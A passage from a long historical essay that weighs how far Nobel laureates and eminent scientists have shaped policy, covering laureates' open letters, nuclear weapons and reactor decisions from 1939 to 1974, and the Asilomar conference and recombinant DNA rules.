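| June 2016 | More than 100 laureates, later 186 | Greenpeace should end its campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops, and governments should reject it | Greenpeace continued; governments differed |
| 2020 | 81 science laureates | Elect Joe Biden | He won |
| June 2024 | 16 economics laureates | Prefer Biden's economic policies to Donald Trump's | Trump won the election |
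| October 2024 | 23 economics laureates | Elect Kamala Harris | She lost |
| December 2024 | 77 laureates | The Senate should reject Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as health secretary | The Senate confirmed him by 52 votes to 48 |

The 2016 letter emphasised Golden Rice, a GM variety meant to reduce the vitamin A deficiency that blinds and kills children in poor countries. Its signatories asked Greenpeace to abandon its campaign, as the South China Morning Post reported, and asked governments to reject it, according to ISAAA's *110 Nobel Laureates Sign Letter Calling Greenpeace to Stop GMO Opposition* (2016). Richard Roberts, who organised the letter, had shared the 1993 medicine prize for a discovery in genetics. He was also chief scientific officer of New England Biolabs, a biotechnology company, so he had both knowledge of the field and a professional interest in it.

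The letter would have looked successful in 2021, when the Philippines approved commercial planting of Golden Rice, and unsuccessful in 2024, when a Philippine appeal court blocked it after a legal challenge by Greenpeace and a farmers' group. Neither event shows what effect the letter had, because the Philippine authorities also had to consider safety data, farmers' objections and their own law.

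The number of signatures can mislead too. Support Precision Agriculture's *186 Laureates Supporting Precision Agriculture (GMOs)* lists many physicists, whose prizes are little evidence that they know about crops. If they trusted the biologists who signed, their signatures add less evidence than independent judgments would, which was Goldman's worry about counting experts.

Economics laureates were closer to their own subject when they wrote about the 2024 election. In a letter quoted by Political Wire, 23 of them, including Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu, said that Harris's policies would produce stronger and fairer growth. A famous signature can attract scrutiny as well as respect. After 16 laureates criticised Trump in June, The European Conservative's *Euros & Dollars* seized on a mistake about how long Biden had been in office and asked why anyone should trust them on harder questions.

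The experiment on *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden, which found that the endorsement left opinions of the candidates unchanged, is better evidence of whether endorsements sway voters than either election result. Harris lost, but the economists' letter could have won over one voter in a thousand and still left her behind. Biden won in 2020, but he might have won by the same margin without the 81 laureates in *Physics World*'s report.

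Nobel Prizes do not guarantee public attention, the first step from prestige to influence. Several days after 68 laureates endorsed Obama in a 2012 letter, few major news organisations had covered it, according to Physics Today's *Sixty-eight Nobel scientists support Obama, criticize Romney* (2012). Obama won the election despite the letter's limited early coverage.

The letter against Kennedy had a smaller and better-defined audience. Wang (2024), in *Don’t confirm RFK Jr. for HHS, 77 Nobel laureates urge the Senate*, reported that the signatories called him unfit to lead the Department of Health and Human Services. Common Dreams quoted Roberts, who drafted this letter too, as saying he hoped some senators would read it and reconsider. Mediaite's *READ: 77 Nobel Laureates Warn Senate Against Confirming RFK Jr.* (2024) described the letter as an unprecedented step for people who usually avoid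 political controversy. Laureates had been signing political letters for decades, though opposing a cabinet nominee may have been new.

Kennedy would have lost if three of the senators who voted for him had voted against him. Mitch McConnell, the only Republican to vote against him, had survived polio as a child, so he had a reason to care about vaccines apart from the letter. Another Republican, the doctor Bill Cassidy, voted for Kennedy after obtaining promises about vaccine policy. If the letter strengthened Cassidy's position in those talks, it had some influence that can't be seen in the final vote, but it had none if he would have demanded the same promises anyway. Senators' private correspondence and the dates when they made up their minds would be better evidence of the letter's influence than the result.

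Letters are also a biased sample of laureates' attempts to influence policy. Scientists who can persuade a minister in private don't need to publish a letter, and scientists tend to organise letters when a decision is already going against them. We would therefore expect a high failure rate even if laureates were quite persuasive.

Kroto's grant remains the clearest case here of a prize changing a decision. The people who changed their minds were experts judging research, and the decision benefited the laureate himself. Changing a law is a much harder test of a prize's influence, because legislators have voters and parties to satisfy. Maskin's work on election bills would be a good place to look for such influence. A researcher could compare the drafts from before and after he testified, and check whether experts without a Nobel had already asked for the same changes.

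## Nuclear physics: scientists' influence on weapons and reactor policy, 1939 to 1974

Physicists advised the American government on nuclear weapons and reactors from 1939 onwards, and the surviving documents show both what they asked for and what officials did. The physicists' prestige may have decided policy, or officials may have made up their own minds and quoted famous scientists whose advice suited them. Either could explain why officials followed advice they liked, so the most useful cases for deciding between them are those where eminent scientists asked for something officials did not want.

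### Einstein's letter

In the summer of 1939 three Hungarian refugee physicists, Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. They persuaded Albert Einstein, the most famous physicist in the world, to sign a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt. Einstein told Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible, and urged him to support American research.

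Einstein's name did not win the president's attention quickly. Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of Roosevelt's, had to wait until 11 October to present the letter in person, according to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*. Roosevelt worried about the cost and made no commitment that day, but Sachs won him over at breakfast the next morning. Roosevelt then set up a small committee on uranium. Its first grant, in February 1940, was $6,000 for experiments at Columbia University by Enrico Fermi, an Italian Nobel laureate. Later that year the committee came under Vannevar Bush, the engineer who organised American science for the war. It stopped admitting foreign-born members in deference to the Army and Navy, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*, so the people who had started the effort could no longer serve on the committee.

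In *A bomb without Einstein?*, the historian Wellerstein (2014) doubts that Einstein's letter made much difference to when the United States got the bomb. By early 1941 the uranium committee had concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely soon. Britain's MAUD committee then found that a bomb would be much easier to build than the Americans thought, and Bush took over the work and accelerated it. Wellerstein admits that nobody can test what would have happened without the letter, but a new technical finding seems to have moved officials more than Einstein's fame did.

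Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt became more useful to the government after the bombing of Hiroshima. Officials included copies in many early printings of their report on the Manhattan Project. Einstein was a well-known pacifist, so evidence that he had thought a bomb necessary made it harder for others to object.

Officials had already used scientific prestige to avoid a review of the project. In March 1945 an unnamed public servant passed on rumours that Bush had sold Roosevelt "a lemon", and suggested asking outside scientists to check. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, responded by showing Roosevelt a list of the scientists working on the bomb, including "four Nobel Prize men" (Stimson, 1947, *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*). The list was good evidence of competence, and the bomb did work, but Stimson had answered a proposal for an independent check by citing the reputations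 of the people who would have been checked.

### The Franck Report and the Scientific Panel

In May 1945 Stimson formed the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials and science administrators, to advise on the use of the bomb and on postwar atomic policy. A Scientific Panel of four physicists assisted it: J. Robert Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

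Scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory objected to a surprise attack. A group led by James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics, finished a report on 11 June 1945 that proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement and start an arms race. The group expected other countries to catch up within about ten years.

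Franck took the report to Washington the next day, and an aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was away. Compton attached a note criticising the report for ignoring the lives the bomb might save. Stimson may never have read the report, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of it, later said he and his colleagues had felt surrounded by a "soundproof wall".

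On 16 June, the Scientific Panel reported that it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945, *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*). The panel added that scientists had no special competence in the political, social and military problems of atomic power. Franck's group had likewise claimed no authority on national policy. Both groups still gave political advice. Their expertise in physics could help them judge whether a demonstration bomb would go off, but not whether it would persuade Japan's leaders to surrender.

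Scientific standing does not explain why the Panel fared better, because Franck had a Nobel Prize, as did every Panel member except Oppenheimer. The Panel had a formal route to Stimson, and its conclusion matched a recommendation the Interim Committee had already made. Panel members attended the meeting on 31 May and could have influenced that recommendation, but the group rejected Lawrence's suggestion there of a demonstration. Compton thought the bomb's use had seemed "a foregone conclusion". General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said that the committee existed less to give advice than to show the public that the military had not decided alone. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014) quotes both men.

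The Panel also recommended telling Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it, and inviting suggestions on how to cooperate. Officials did not take this advice, and President Harry Truman only hinted at the bomb's existence to the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin. When Stimson defended the bombing in 1947, he quoted the Panel's endorsement of military use and its disclaimer of political competence, but left out its recommendation to tell other countries. He also wrote that he had reached his conclusions independently. This episode closely fits the sceptical reading, because the scientists' approval gave officials something to cite and there is little sign that it changed what they did.

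### How scientists helped to defeat a bill

Scientists had much more success in influencing postwar atomic legislation. The War Department drafted the May–Johnson bill, which would have given a commission that military officers could help run sweeping powers over atomic research. In October 1945, Truman asked Congress to pass it quickly. Bush and Groves testified for it, and Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence found it acceptable. But many scientists at Chicago and at Oak Ridge, the project's uranium plant in Tennessee, objected to military control in peacetime and to penalties for security violations of up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

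The House committee allowed one day of hearings on the bill. Szilard and others went to Washington, met members of Congress and demanded more. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how they formed a federation with a small office and one secretary, and won the support of groups including the League of Women Voters and a large association of trade unions. The committee added a second day, the bill stalled in the Senate, and Truman withdrew his support. In December, Brien McMahon, a first-term senator looking for an issue to make his own, introduced a replacement bill.

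The May–Johnson bill failed even though more of the government's best-known scientific advisers accepted it than fought it, so eminence did not decide the outcome. Most of the bill's opponents were young and unknown, although they included Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. They shared the prestige of having built the bomb, which made newspapers and legislators curious about them, and they had organisation, allies and the support of an ambitious senator.

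The scientists' victory was also incomplete, because they had helped to decide who would control atomic energy but not how openly they could discuss it. In February 1946 Groves leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada to the press, which badly weakened the campaign against secrecy, as Wellerstein (2013) recounts in *Liminal 1946*. Congress then added to the bill a committee to represent the military, FBI checks on employees with access to secrets, and a penalty of death or life imprisonment for the worst breaches. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge of a government monopoly.

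The scientists had even less success abroad. Oppenheimer helped design a plan for an international authority that would control uranium and inspect facilities, a distant precursor of recent proposals for a similar agency for AI. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspection or on when America would give up its bombs.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether to rush development of a hydrogen bomb. The weapon, then called the Super, would use an atomic bomb to fuse hydrogen nuclei and might release up to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, whose members included Fermi and another physics laureate, Isidor Rabi. They had been advising the commission for years, so if they failed to persuade it, lack of access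 could not be the reason.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but no member would endorse a high-priority programme to build one. Six members said that nobody should ever build it because it could become "a weapon of genocide". Fermi and Rabi, who called it "an evil thing considered in any light", wanted Truman to invite other nations to join a pledge against it.

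The advice mixed physics with strategy and ethics. Lee DuBridge, one of the six, supplied a calculation that a physicist was well qualified to make, which Galison and Bernstein (1989) reproduce in their history *In Any Light*. The area that a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so 1,000 times the energy would destroy only

1,000^(2/3) = 100 times the area.

Much of the area that the proposed hydrogen bomb, the Super, would destroy would lie outside any realistic target. About 30 atomic bombs could destroy such a target just as well. The materials for one Super could instead make about eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, DuBridge thought the Super would be only two or three times cheaper for the same destruction. But his expertise did not equip him to judge whether giving it up would impress Stalin.

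The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, complained that the scientists had exceeded their jurisdiction by advising on strategy, according to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*. They had a point. Henry Smyth, the physicist on the Atomic Energy Commission, voted with the 3–2 majority against the hydrogen bomb but admitted his "lack of special competence" in such questions, in the memorandum that Lilienthal (1949), the commission's chairman, sent to Truman. The military's competence was also in doubt. A Pentagon official conceded that its analysts had not thought deeply about how to use the weapon, and the Joint Chiefs themselves ruled on whether military advantage outweighed moral objections.

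The scientists were easier to attack because they had changed their positions. Oppenheimer and Fermi had supported work on the hydrogen bomb during the war, opposed it in late 1945, supported it again by 1947, and opposed it in 1949. Galison and Bernstein find reasons for each change, but Lewis Strauss, a commissioner who wanted the bomb, pointed out to Truman that some of the committee's members had once urged its development.

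Teller had worked on the idea of a hydrogen bomb since 1942. He and Lawrence lobbied Strauss and McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. Arthur Compton's brother Karl, a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote to Truman in favour of the weapon. Officials could find distinguished physicists on either side. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, had the deciding vote on the three-man group that advised Truman. He heard out his friend Oppenheimer, but asked how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example.

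Truman had already decided when he met the three men on 31 January 1950, and the meeting lasted seven minutes, according to Oxford University Press. He announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue, and in March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, as The New York Review of Books reported. Teller's lobbying helped keep the proposal alive, but Truman was also under pressure from the Soviet test, the Joint Chiefs and threats from Congress to make the issue public, and he probably needed little persuading. Teller mattered more in 1951, when he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that worked. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist York later judged that Oppenheimer's committee had been basically right. Even if he was correct, a good argument from the country's most respected physicists did not change Truman's decision.

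### The hearing that removed Oppenheimer

In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission, now under Strauss, suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. The charges covered his past links with Communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. At a hearing the following spring, the commission's lawyer pressed him on the 1949 report. Oppenheimer conceded that the statement he had signed opposed the weapon altogether, not just a crash programme to build it, according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. Rabi and Fermi supported him. Teller testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in hands he understood better and therefore trusted more (hearing transcript, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002).

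The commission voted 4–1 to withhold Oppenheimer's clearance, with Smyth dissenting. The majority cited his character and associations, not his advice on the hydrogen bomb, but most historians doubt that the hearing would have taken place if he had not opposed the bomb and made an enemy of Strauss. In 2022 the Department of Energy annulled the decision because the process was unfair.

The hearing makes it harder to infer scientists' influence by comparing their later advice with policy. If a government removes advisers who disagree with it, and others notice, officials and their remaining advisers will tend to agree regardless of who persuaded whom. Teller's career shows the same selection. Many physicists shunned him after his testimony, but he kept his influence in Washington for decades. Bourdieu's distinction between the respect of competitors and authority in institutions fits him well,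 as it does several physicists who later disputed climate science.

### Pauling's petition and the test ban

Linus Pauling's warnings about radioactive fallout were better founded than his campaign for vitamin C, which made him an example of an expert straying outside his field. In 1957 he and colleagues wrote an appeal for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests, and about 2,000 American scientists signed it within weeks. In January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations a version with more than 9,000 signatures from dozens of countries, including about three dozen from Nobel laureates. He already had a Nobel Prize in chemistry, but the government treated him as a suspect. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded the names of the people who had helped him collect signatures, and he refused to give them.

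The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused nuclear tests in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States soon followed. In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Teller urged the Senate to reject it, but the Senate approved it 80 to 19. It took effect on 10 October, the day the Nobel committee announced that Pauling had won the Peace Prize.

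That coincidence can make Pauling's influence look greater than it was. In the five years between the petition and the treaty, the Cuban missile crisis frightened both governments, and negotiators stopped trying to ban underground tests, which were hard to detect without inspectors. The treaty also gave Pauling only part of what he wanted. The United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground.

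Jerome Wiesner, President John F. Kennedy's science adviser, nevertheless later gave much of the credit for moving Kennedy towards the treaty to Pauling and two campaigning groups, SANE and Women Strike for Peace. Lawrence Wittner's history *Resisting the Bomb* similarly credits a worldwide movement against nuclear weapons. Neither account separates the petition's effect from that of the wider movement. Parents could worry about radioactive strontium in milk without a warning from a prize-winning chemist, but scientists had to measure it and explain what it might do to children. Pauling's standing probably helped him collect signatures and attract reporters, and the movement gave politicians a reason to care.

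### Who judged whether reactors were safe

Under the 1946 Act, there were no private nuclear developers for the government to defer to. In 1954, Congress allowed companies to build and run reactors under licence, and asked the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage this industry and to protect the public from it.

Eminent scientists were not always lenient regulators. Teller, who pressed so hard for the hydrogen bomb, chaired the commission's first reactor safety committee. In 1950 it proposed a rule of thumb for the distance around a reactor within which nobody should live:

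distance in miles = 0.01 × √(heat output in kilowatts)

The rule would have required about 17 miles around a modern reactor producing 3 million kilowatts of heat. That would have kept large plants far from the cities they were meant to supply, and the commission later allowed much shorter distances for reactors inside strong containment buildings.

In June 1956 a successor committee advised that there was too little evidence that an experimental reactor planned near Detroit would be safe. The commission issued a construction permit two months later and at first kept the advice from the public. Congress responded in 1957 by making the committee permanent by law and requiring it to publish its reports on licence applications. The reactor partly melted down in 1966, but nobody was hurt.

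Glenn Seaborg, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who had signed the Franck Report, chaired the commission from 1961 to 1971. The country's chief nuclear regulator was therefore a celebrated scientist who believed strongly in nuclear power. James Schlesinger, the economist who replaced him, told industry executives that his agency's job was to serve the public, not to fight the industry's battles. The change is consistent with Kwak's theory that regulators adopt the outlook of people they admire, but it proves little because Schlesinger had another reason to change course. Shortly before he took over, the commission had lost a major court case over its neglect of environmental law.

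By then the commission's own engineers were raising doubts. In small tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, emergency cooling water escaped before it reached a model reactor core. At hearings that began in 1972, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an independent group, used doubts from within government laboratories to challenge the commission's rules. Its leading physicist, Henry Kendall, won his Nobel Prize only in 1990, so the prize cannot explain his influence. In 1973 the commission tightened its rules, lowering the maximum permitted temperature of the fuel's metal casing in an accident from 2,300°F to 2,200°F.

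In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety in January 1975, while another agency took over research and weapons. One reason for the split was distrust of the old arrangement. Another was that the energy crisis made politicians want an agency devoted to energy research.

| Question | Atomic Energy Commission, 1954 to 1974 | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, from 1975 |
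|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The commission, which also promoted nuclear power | The commission, with no duty to promote it |
| Who supplies the evidence? | Companies and the commission's laboratories | Mostly companies, with some research by the commission |
| Who checks it? | The commission's staff and its expert committee | The new commission's staff and the same expert committee |
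| Can the authority say no? | Yes, but refusing would hold back an industry it had to encourage | Yes, without that conflict |

On paper, the Atomic Energy Commission was a strict regulator that set the standards, ran laboratories and could refuse a licence. Its weakness was that it had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, a conflict that would have existed without any famous scientists. Splitting the commission in 1974 removed that conflict but left the new regulator dependent on companies for much of its evidence.

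### When the advice was unwelcome

Officials usually overrode unwelcome advice when they could decide in private. Stimson's committee did not adopt Franck's proposal, Truman overruled Oppenheimer's committee, and the Atomic Energy Commission licensed the Detroit reactor against its own experts' advice. Secrecy helped officials in all three cases. In November 1949, for example, Truman barred government employees and scientific advisers from discussing the hydrogen bomb publicly, so most of the people who understood the case against it could not explain it to voters.

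Scientists were more successful when they could take a dispute to Congress or the public, as they did over the May–Johnson bill, fallout and emergency cooling. But they also had strong allies on these issues, and historians remember successful campaigns more readily than failed ones, so publicity may not explain their success. Still, the pattern is evidence against the idea that prestige alone decided policy. The sceptical reading explains most of the private decisions, but it overlooks what scientists could do when officials did not control who heard them.

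## Genomics: scientists who proposed their own rules, from Asilomar to gene editing

The physicists of the 1940s mostly advised officials in private, and officials often overruled them. In the 1970s, a group of biologists publicly announced limits on their own research before any government asked for them, and the later American rules started from their proposals.

Their subject was recombinant DNA, which scientists make by cutting pieces of DNA from different organisms and joining them together. Bacteria that take in the new DNA copy it as they multiply, and some can then make useful substances such as human insulin.

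### The pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing an experiment that would put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. In 1973 researchers at a conference heard that a new enzyme could splice DNA from almost any source, and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to consider the dangers. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that the Academy put Berg in charge. Donald Fredrickson had a stake in the story because he directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, for most of the controversy.

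In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked NIH to consider setting up a committee to write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting.

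Of the eleven signatories, only James Watson had a Nobel Prize at the time. David Baltimore won his in 1975, Daniel Nathans in 1978 and Berg in 1980, so the group's influence came from work that other biologists already admired. The signatories were also giving up experiments of their own, which made the warning more believable. They had also guessed correctly what their rivals would do next. Time's *Doomsday* reports that other laboratories were asking for plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry new genes into bacteria, and that Berg was shocked to learn some wanted them for the kind of tumour-virus experiment he had dropped. Many scientists protested against the pause, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that all of them observed it.

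### Four days at Asilomar

The international meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg chose the final list of about 150 participants, nearly all of them molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting was over. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, argued in an open letter to the meeting that molecular biologists could not regulate this work wisely on their own, but the participants never formally discussed the letter.

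On the third evening a panel of lawyers described what could happen to a laboratory whose bacteria made someone ill. One suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with the final say over research. By Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to agree on something before they left. The organisers spent the night writing a statement, and Berg called for a vote on it the next day. The meeting adopted it, with four or five people voting against. Watson and Joshua Lederberg, the only Nobel laureates on the list of participants, were among them. Watson voted against it although he had signed the call for a pause, and Lederberg feared that recommendations would become legislation.

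Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, proposed that the precautions for each experiment should match its estimated risk. At the lowest of four levels, researchers would wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench, and at the highest they would work behind air locks and shower when leaving. The riskier experiments would also need weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Researchers were not to splice toxin genes or DNA from the most dangerous germs, or grow more than ten litres of bacteria that could make something harmful. Standards would start high and change as researchers learned more.

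NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. In June 1976 the agency replaced it with detailed guidelines, which NIH (1976) described as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. Fredrickson had consulted specialists in law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment as well as biologists. In this case, scientists' standing helped produce a binding rule, and a public authority made it stricter than the scientists had proposed. But the rule bound only researchers funded by NIH, and later those funded by other federal agencies, while compliance was voluntary for companies.

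### What the citizens of Cambridge decided

The guidelines came out on the day the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened hearings on a laboratory Harvard wanted to build for this research. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, told the university's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning scientific abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople (the transcript is in *Hypothetical Risk*, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, or MIT). George Wald, a Harvard biologist who had shared the 1967 Nobel Prize in medicine, opposed the research. Baltimore, who worked at MIT and had won the same prize the previous autumn, thought it could go ahead under the guidelines. Because each side had a laureate, councillors could not settle the matter by deferring to a Nobel Prize. The prizes were also little help in judging whether Harvard's building was safe, since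 Wald had won for research on vision and Baltimore for research on tumour viruses.

In July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month ban on the riskier experiments and set up a review board of residents, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. In a memo to the council, the city manager rejected the idea of filling the board with supporters and opponents of the research (City of Cambridge, 1976). The board's members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company, a doctor and a scholar of urban development, none of whom had experience in biological research. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides like a jury, according to Cambridge Day.

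The board agreed unanimously that the work should continue under the NIH guidelines with a few extra safeguards. In February 1977 the council made this law and created a five-member committee to oversee all such experiments in the city, as Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported. The law also covered privately funded laboratories, which the national guidelines did not. Unlike Goldman's novices, who had to choose between experts without learning the subject themselves, the Cambridge board had time to learn. It reached a conclusion that most of the specialists could accept, without simply taking the word of the most eminent. But its question was narrower than the one Congress faced, and it started from rules that NIH had already written.

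Some scientists now credit the hearings with making Cambridge a world centre of biotechnology, according to GBH's *Fifty years later cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026). With Harvard and MIT there, the city would probably have attracted biotechnology companies anyway, though clear local rules may have reassured investors.

### Why Congress passed nothing

Four congressional committees held hearings in 1977. Members' proposals ranged from licensing laboratories to halting recombinant DNA research completely, and two bills got through committee, one in each chamber. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, reports that neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

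By then many of the biologists who had raised the alarm believed they had exaggerated the danger. Sullivan's *Legislative the Laboratories* describes their intensive effort to prevent the strictest provisions, especially those in a bill by Senator Edward Kennedy. At the 1977 meeting of the conference where the controversy had begun four years earlier, 137 delegates signed a letter against the bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*.

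Harvard, by contrast, wanted a national standard that would override stricter local ones, after its experience with Vellucci. Chira reported in *Red Tape and DNA* that the chairman of a House committee asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a new bill, and that Harvard and two other universities formed a group called Friends of DNA, whose newsletter went to about 75 universities. Kennedy defended the right of cities to set stricter rules than Washington. The House and Senate could not easily reconcile these positions, and the dispute would have endangered a bill even without lobbying by scientists. Prestige got the universities unusual access, including a chance to draft the bill, but they did not get the law they wanted either.

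### Who decided under the guidelines

| Question | NIH guidelines, 1976 | Cambridge law, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | NIH, advised mainly by scientists | The council, advised by residents who adopted most of NIH's rules |
| Who supplies the evidence? | Researchers | Researchers |
| Who checks it? | A committee at the researcher's own institution, and NIH | The same bodies, plus a city committee |
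| Can the authority say no? | Yes, to anyone with federal funding | Yes, to anyone in the city |

Like the Atomic Energy Commission, NIH had a conflict of interest because it promoted the research it regulated. Its main sanction was to withhold the grants it existed to award. Supervision by colleagues could also fail. Charles Thomas, a Harvard researcher who had been at Asilomar, was accused of running experiments that needed a safer laboratory than his. The accusation reached NIH only because a local resident complained. NIH and Harvard's medical school later reported that he had essentially followed the guidelines, although he had never obtained NIH's approval for the work.

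NIH relaxed the rules quickly. It issued a looser version at the end of 1978 and soon after added 14 members to its advisory committee, six of them from outside biology. In January 1980 it lowered the precautions for many experiments with a weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which researchers used in about 80% of studies. In July 1981 it exempted work with that strain altogether.

That April, Baltimore and a colleague had proposed going further by making the guidelines a voluntary code with no penalties, much like the commitments AI companies would make four decades later. A working group disagreed, and in February 1982 the committee voted 17–3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The committee rejected Baltimore's proposal even though he had a Nobel Prize in a closely related subject and had helped organise Asilomar.

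The guidelines never covered biological weapons. *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (South Seattle Emerald, 2025) reports that the Asilomar organisers kept these weapons off the agenda, reasoning that a 1972 treaty already banned them. In June 1982, NIH's committee gave the same reason for declining to prohibit the use of recombinant DNA in such weapons, although the Soviet Union had signed the treaty and was secretly violating it.

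### Responsible restraint or a way to keep control

Berg later judged Asilomar a success, with good reason. The biologists acted before anyone was hurt and accepted a delay in work they badly wanted to do. Researchers at Harvard watched a Californian laboratory make a discovery they thought they could have made themselves. The Asilomar statement said that standards should change as researchers learned more, and NIH did change them. The epidemics that people feared have not happened, but Fredrickson thought this should not count as evidence of Asilomar's success, because nobody there could have known it.

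The critics mostly accept that the biologists were sincere, but object to who defined the problem. Wright (1994), in *Molecular Politics*, argued that Asilomar made genetic engineering look like a technical question for biomedical researchers to answer, and that this framing shaped policy for years. In an email quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*, she later called the meeting "an inherently political event" that supported a decision already taken to let NIH develop voluntary controls. The dates are consistent with her account, since NIH had established its committee four months before the conference, but this was no secret, because the biologists had publicly asked for the committee in July 1974. Sheldon Krimsky, who served on the Cambridge board and then wrote *Genetic Alchemy*, a history of the controversy, also thought that the organisers had confined the debate to laboratory accidents.

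*CRISPR Democracy* (Sheila Jasanoff, Krishanu Saha and J. Benjamin Hurlbut, Issues in Science and Technology, 2015) says the Asilomar conference left out ethics, patents, industrial production and the release of modified organisms into fields. People later fought over these issues in the debate about genetically modified crops. Senator Edward Kennedy had complained at the time that the scientists were making public policy, and "making it in private". Hurlbut concludes that self-regulation protects scientists' autonomy for a while and then breeds "reactive distrust" (Hurlbut, 2025, *Taking responsibility*).

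The narrow agenda was practical, because 150 people who could barely agree in four days on how to classify an experiment's hazards were unlikely to agree on who should own a gene. That justifies limiting the scope of one conference, but the critics object that no broader one followed for years.

British officials had much the same scientific evidence as American officials, but their advisory group included trade unionists who represented laboratory workers. British policy differed from American policy between 1976 and 1978, then converged with it as worries about competition with other countries outweighed the unions' reservations. The facts about *E. coli* were therefore consistent with more than one reasonable rule, and the choice depended partly on who sat on the committee.

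The reassurances also deserved less weight than the original warning. The scientists who signed the 1974 letter stood to lose if people believed them. By 1977 several gene-splicing scientists had commercial interests, including Herbert Boyer, who had signed the letter and later co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech. They did have evidence for their new view, including the conclusion of specialists at a 1977 conference that the weakened *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. But Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, accused NIH of loosening the rules "without any scientific criteria whatsoever". The reassurances have since held up better than King's criticism, but a legislator in 1977 had good reason to want them checked by someone with nothing to gain.

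Scientists helped prevent legislation, but Congress had every opportunity to act, and its members disagreed among themselves about local powers.

### The genome project's ethics budget

As the first head of the NIH part of the Human Genome Project, which set out to read all human DNA, Watson initially reserved 3% of its budget for research on the ethical, legal and social implications. Congress later required at least 5%. Watson admitted that one motive for the programme was to avoid being called "a closet eugenicist". *CRISPR Democracy* describes the programme as a defensive move to win public funding and trust.

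The programme paid for studies of privacy, genetic testing and discrimination, and its advisers recommended that genetic test results should not affect people's health insurance. In 2008, Congress passed a law against genetic discrimination by health insurers and employers. The research gave campaigners and legislators arguments and evidence, but the law took a long time to pass and had many other supporters.

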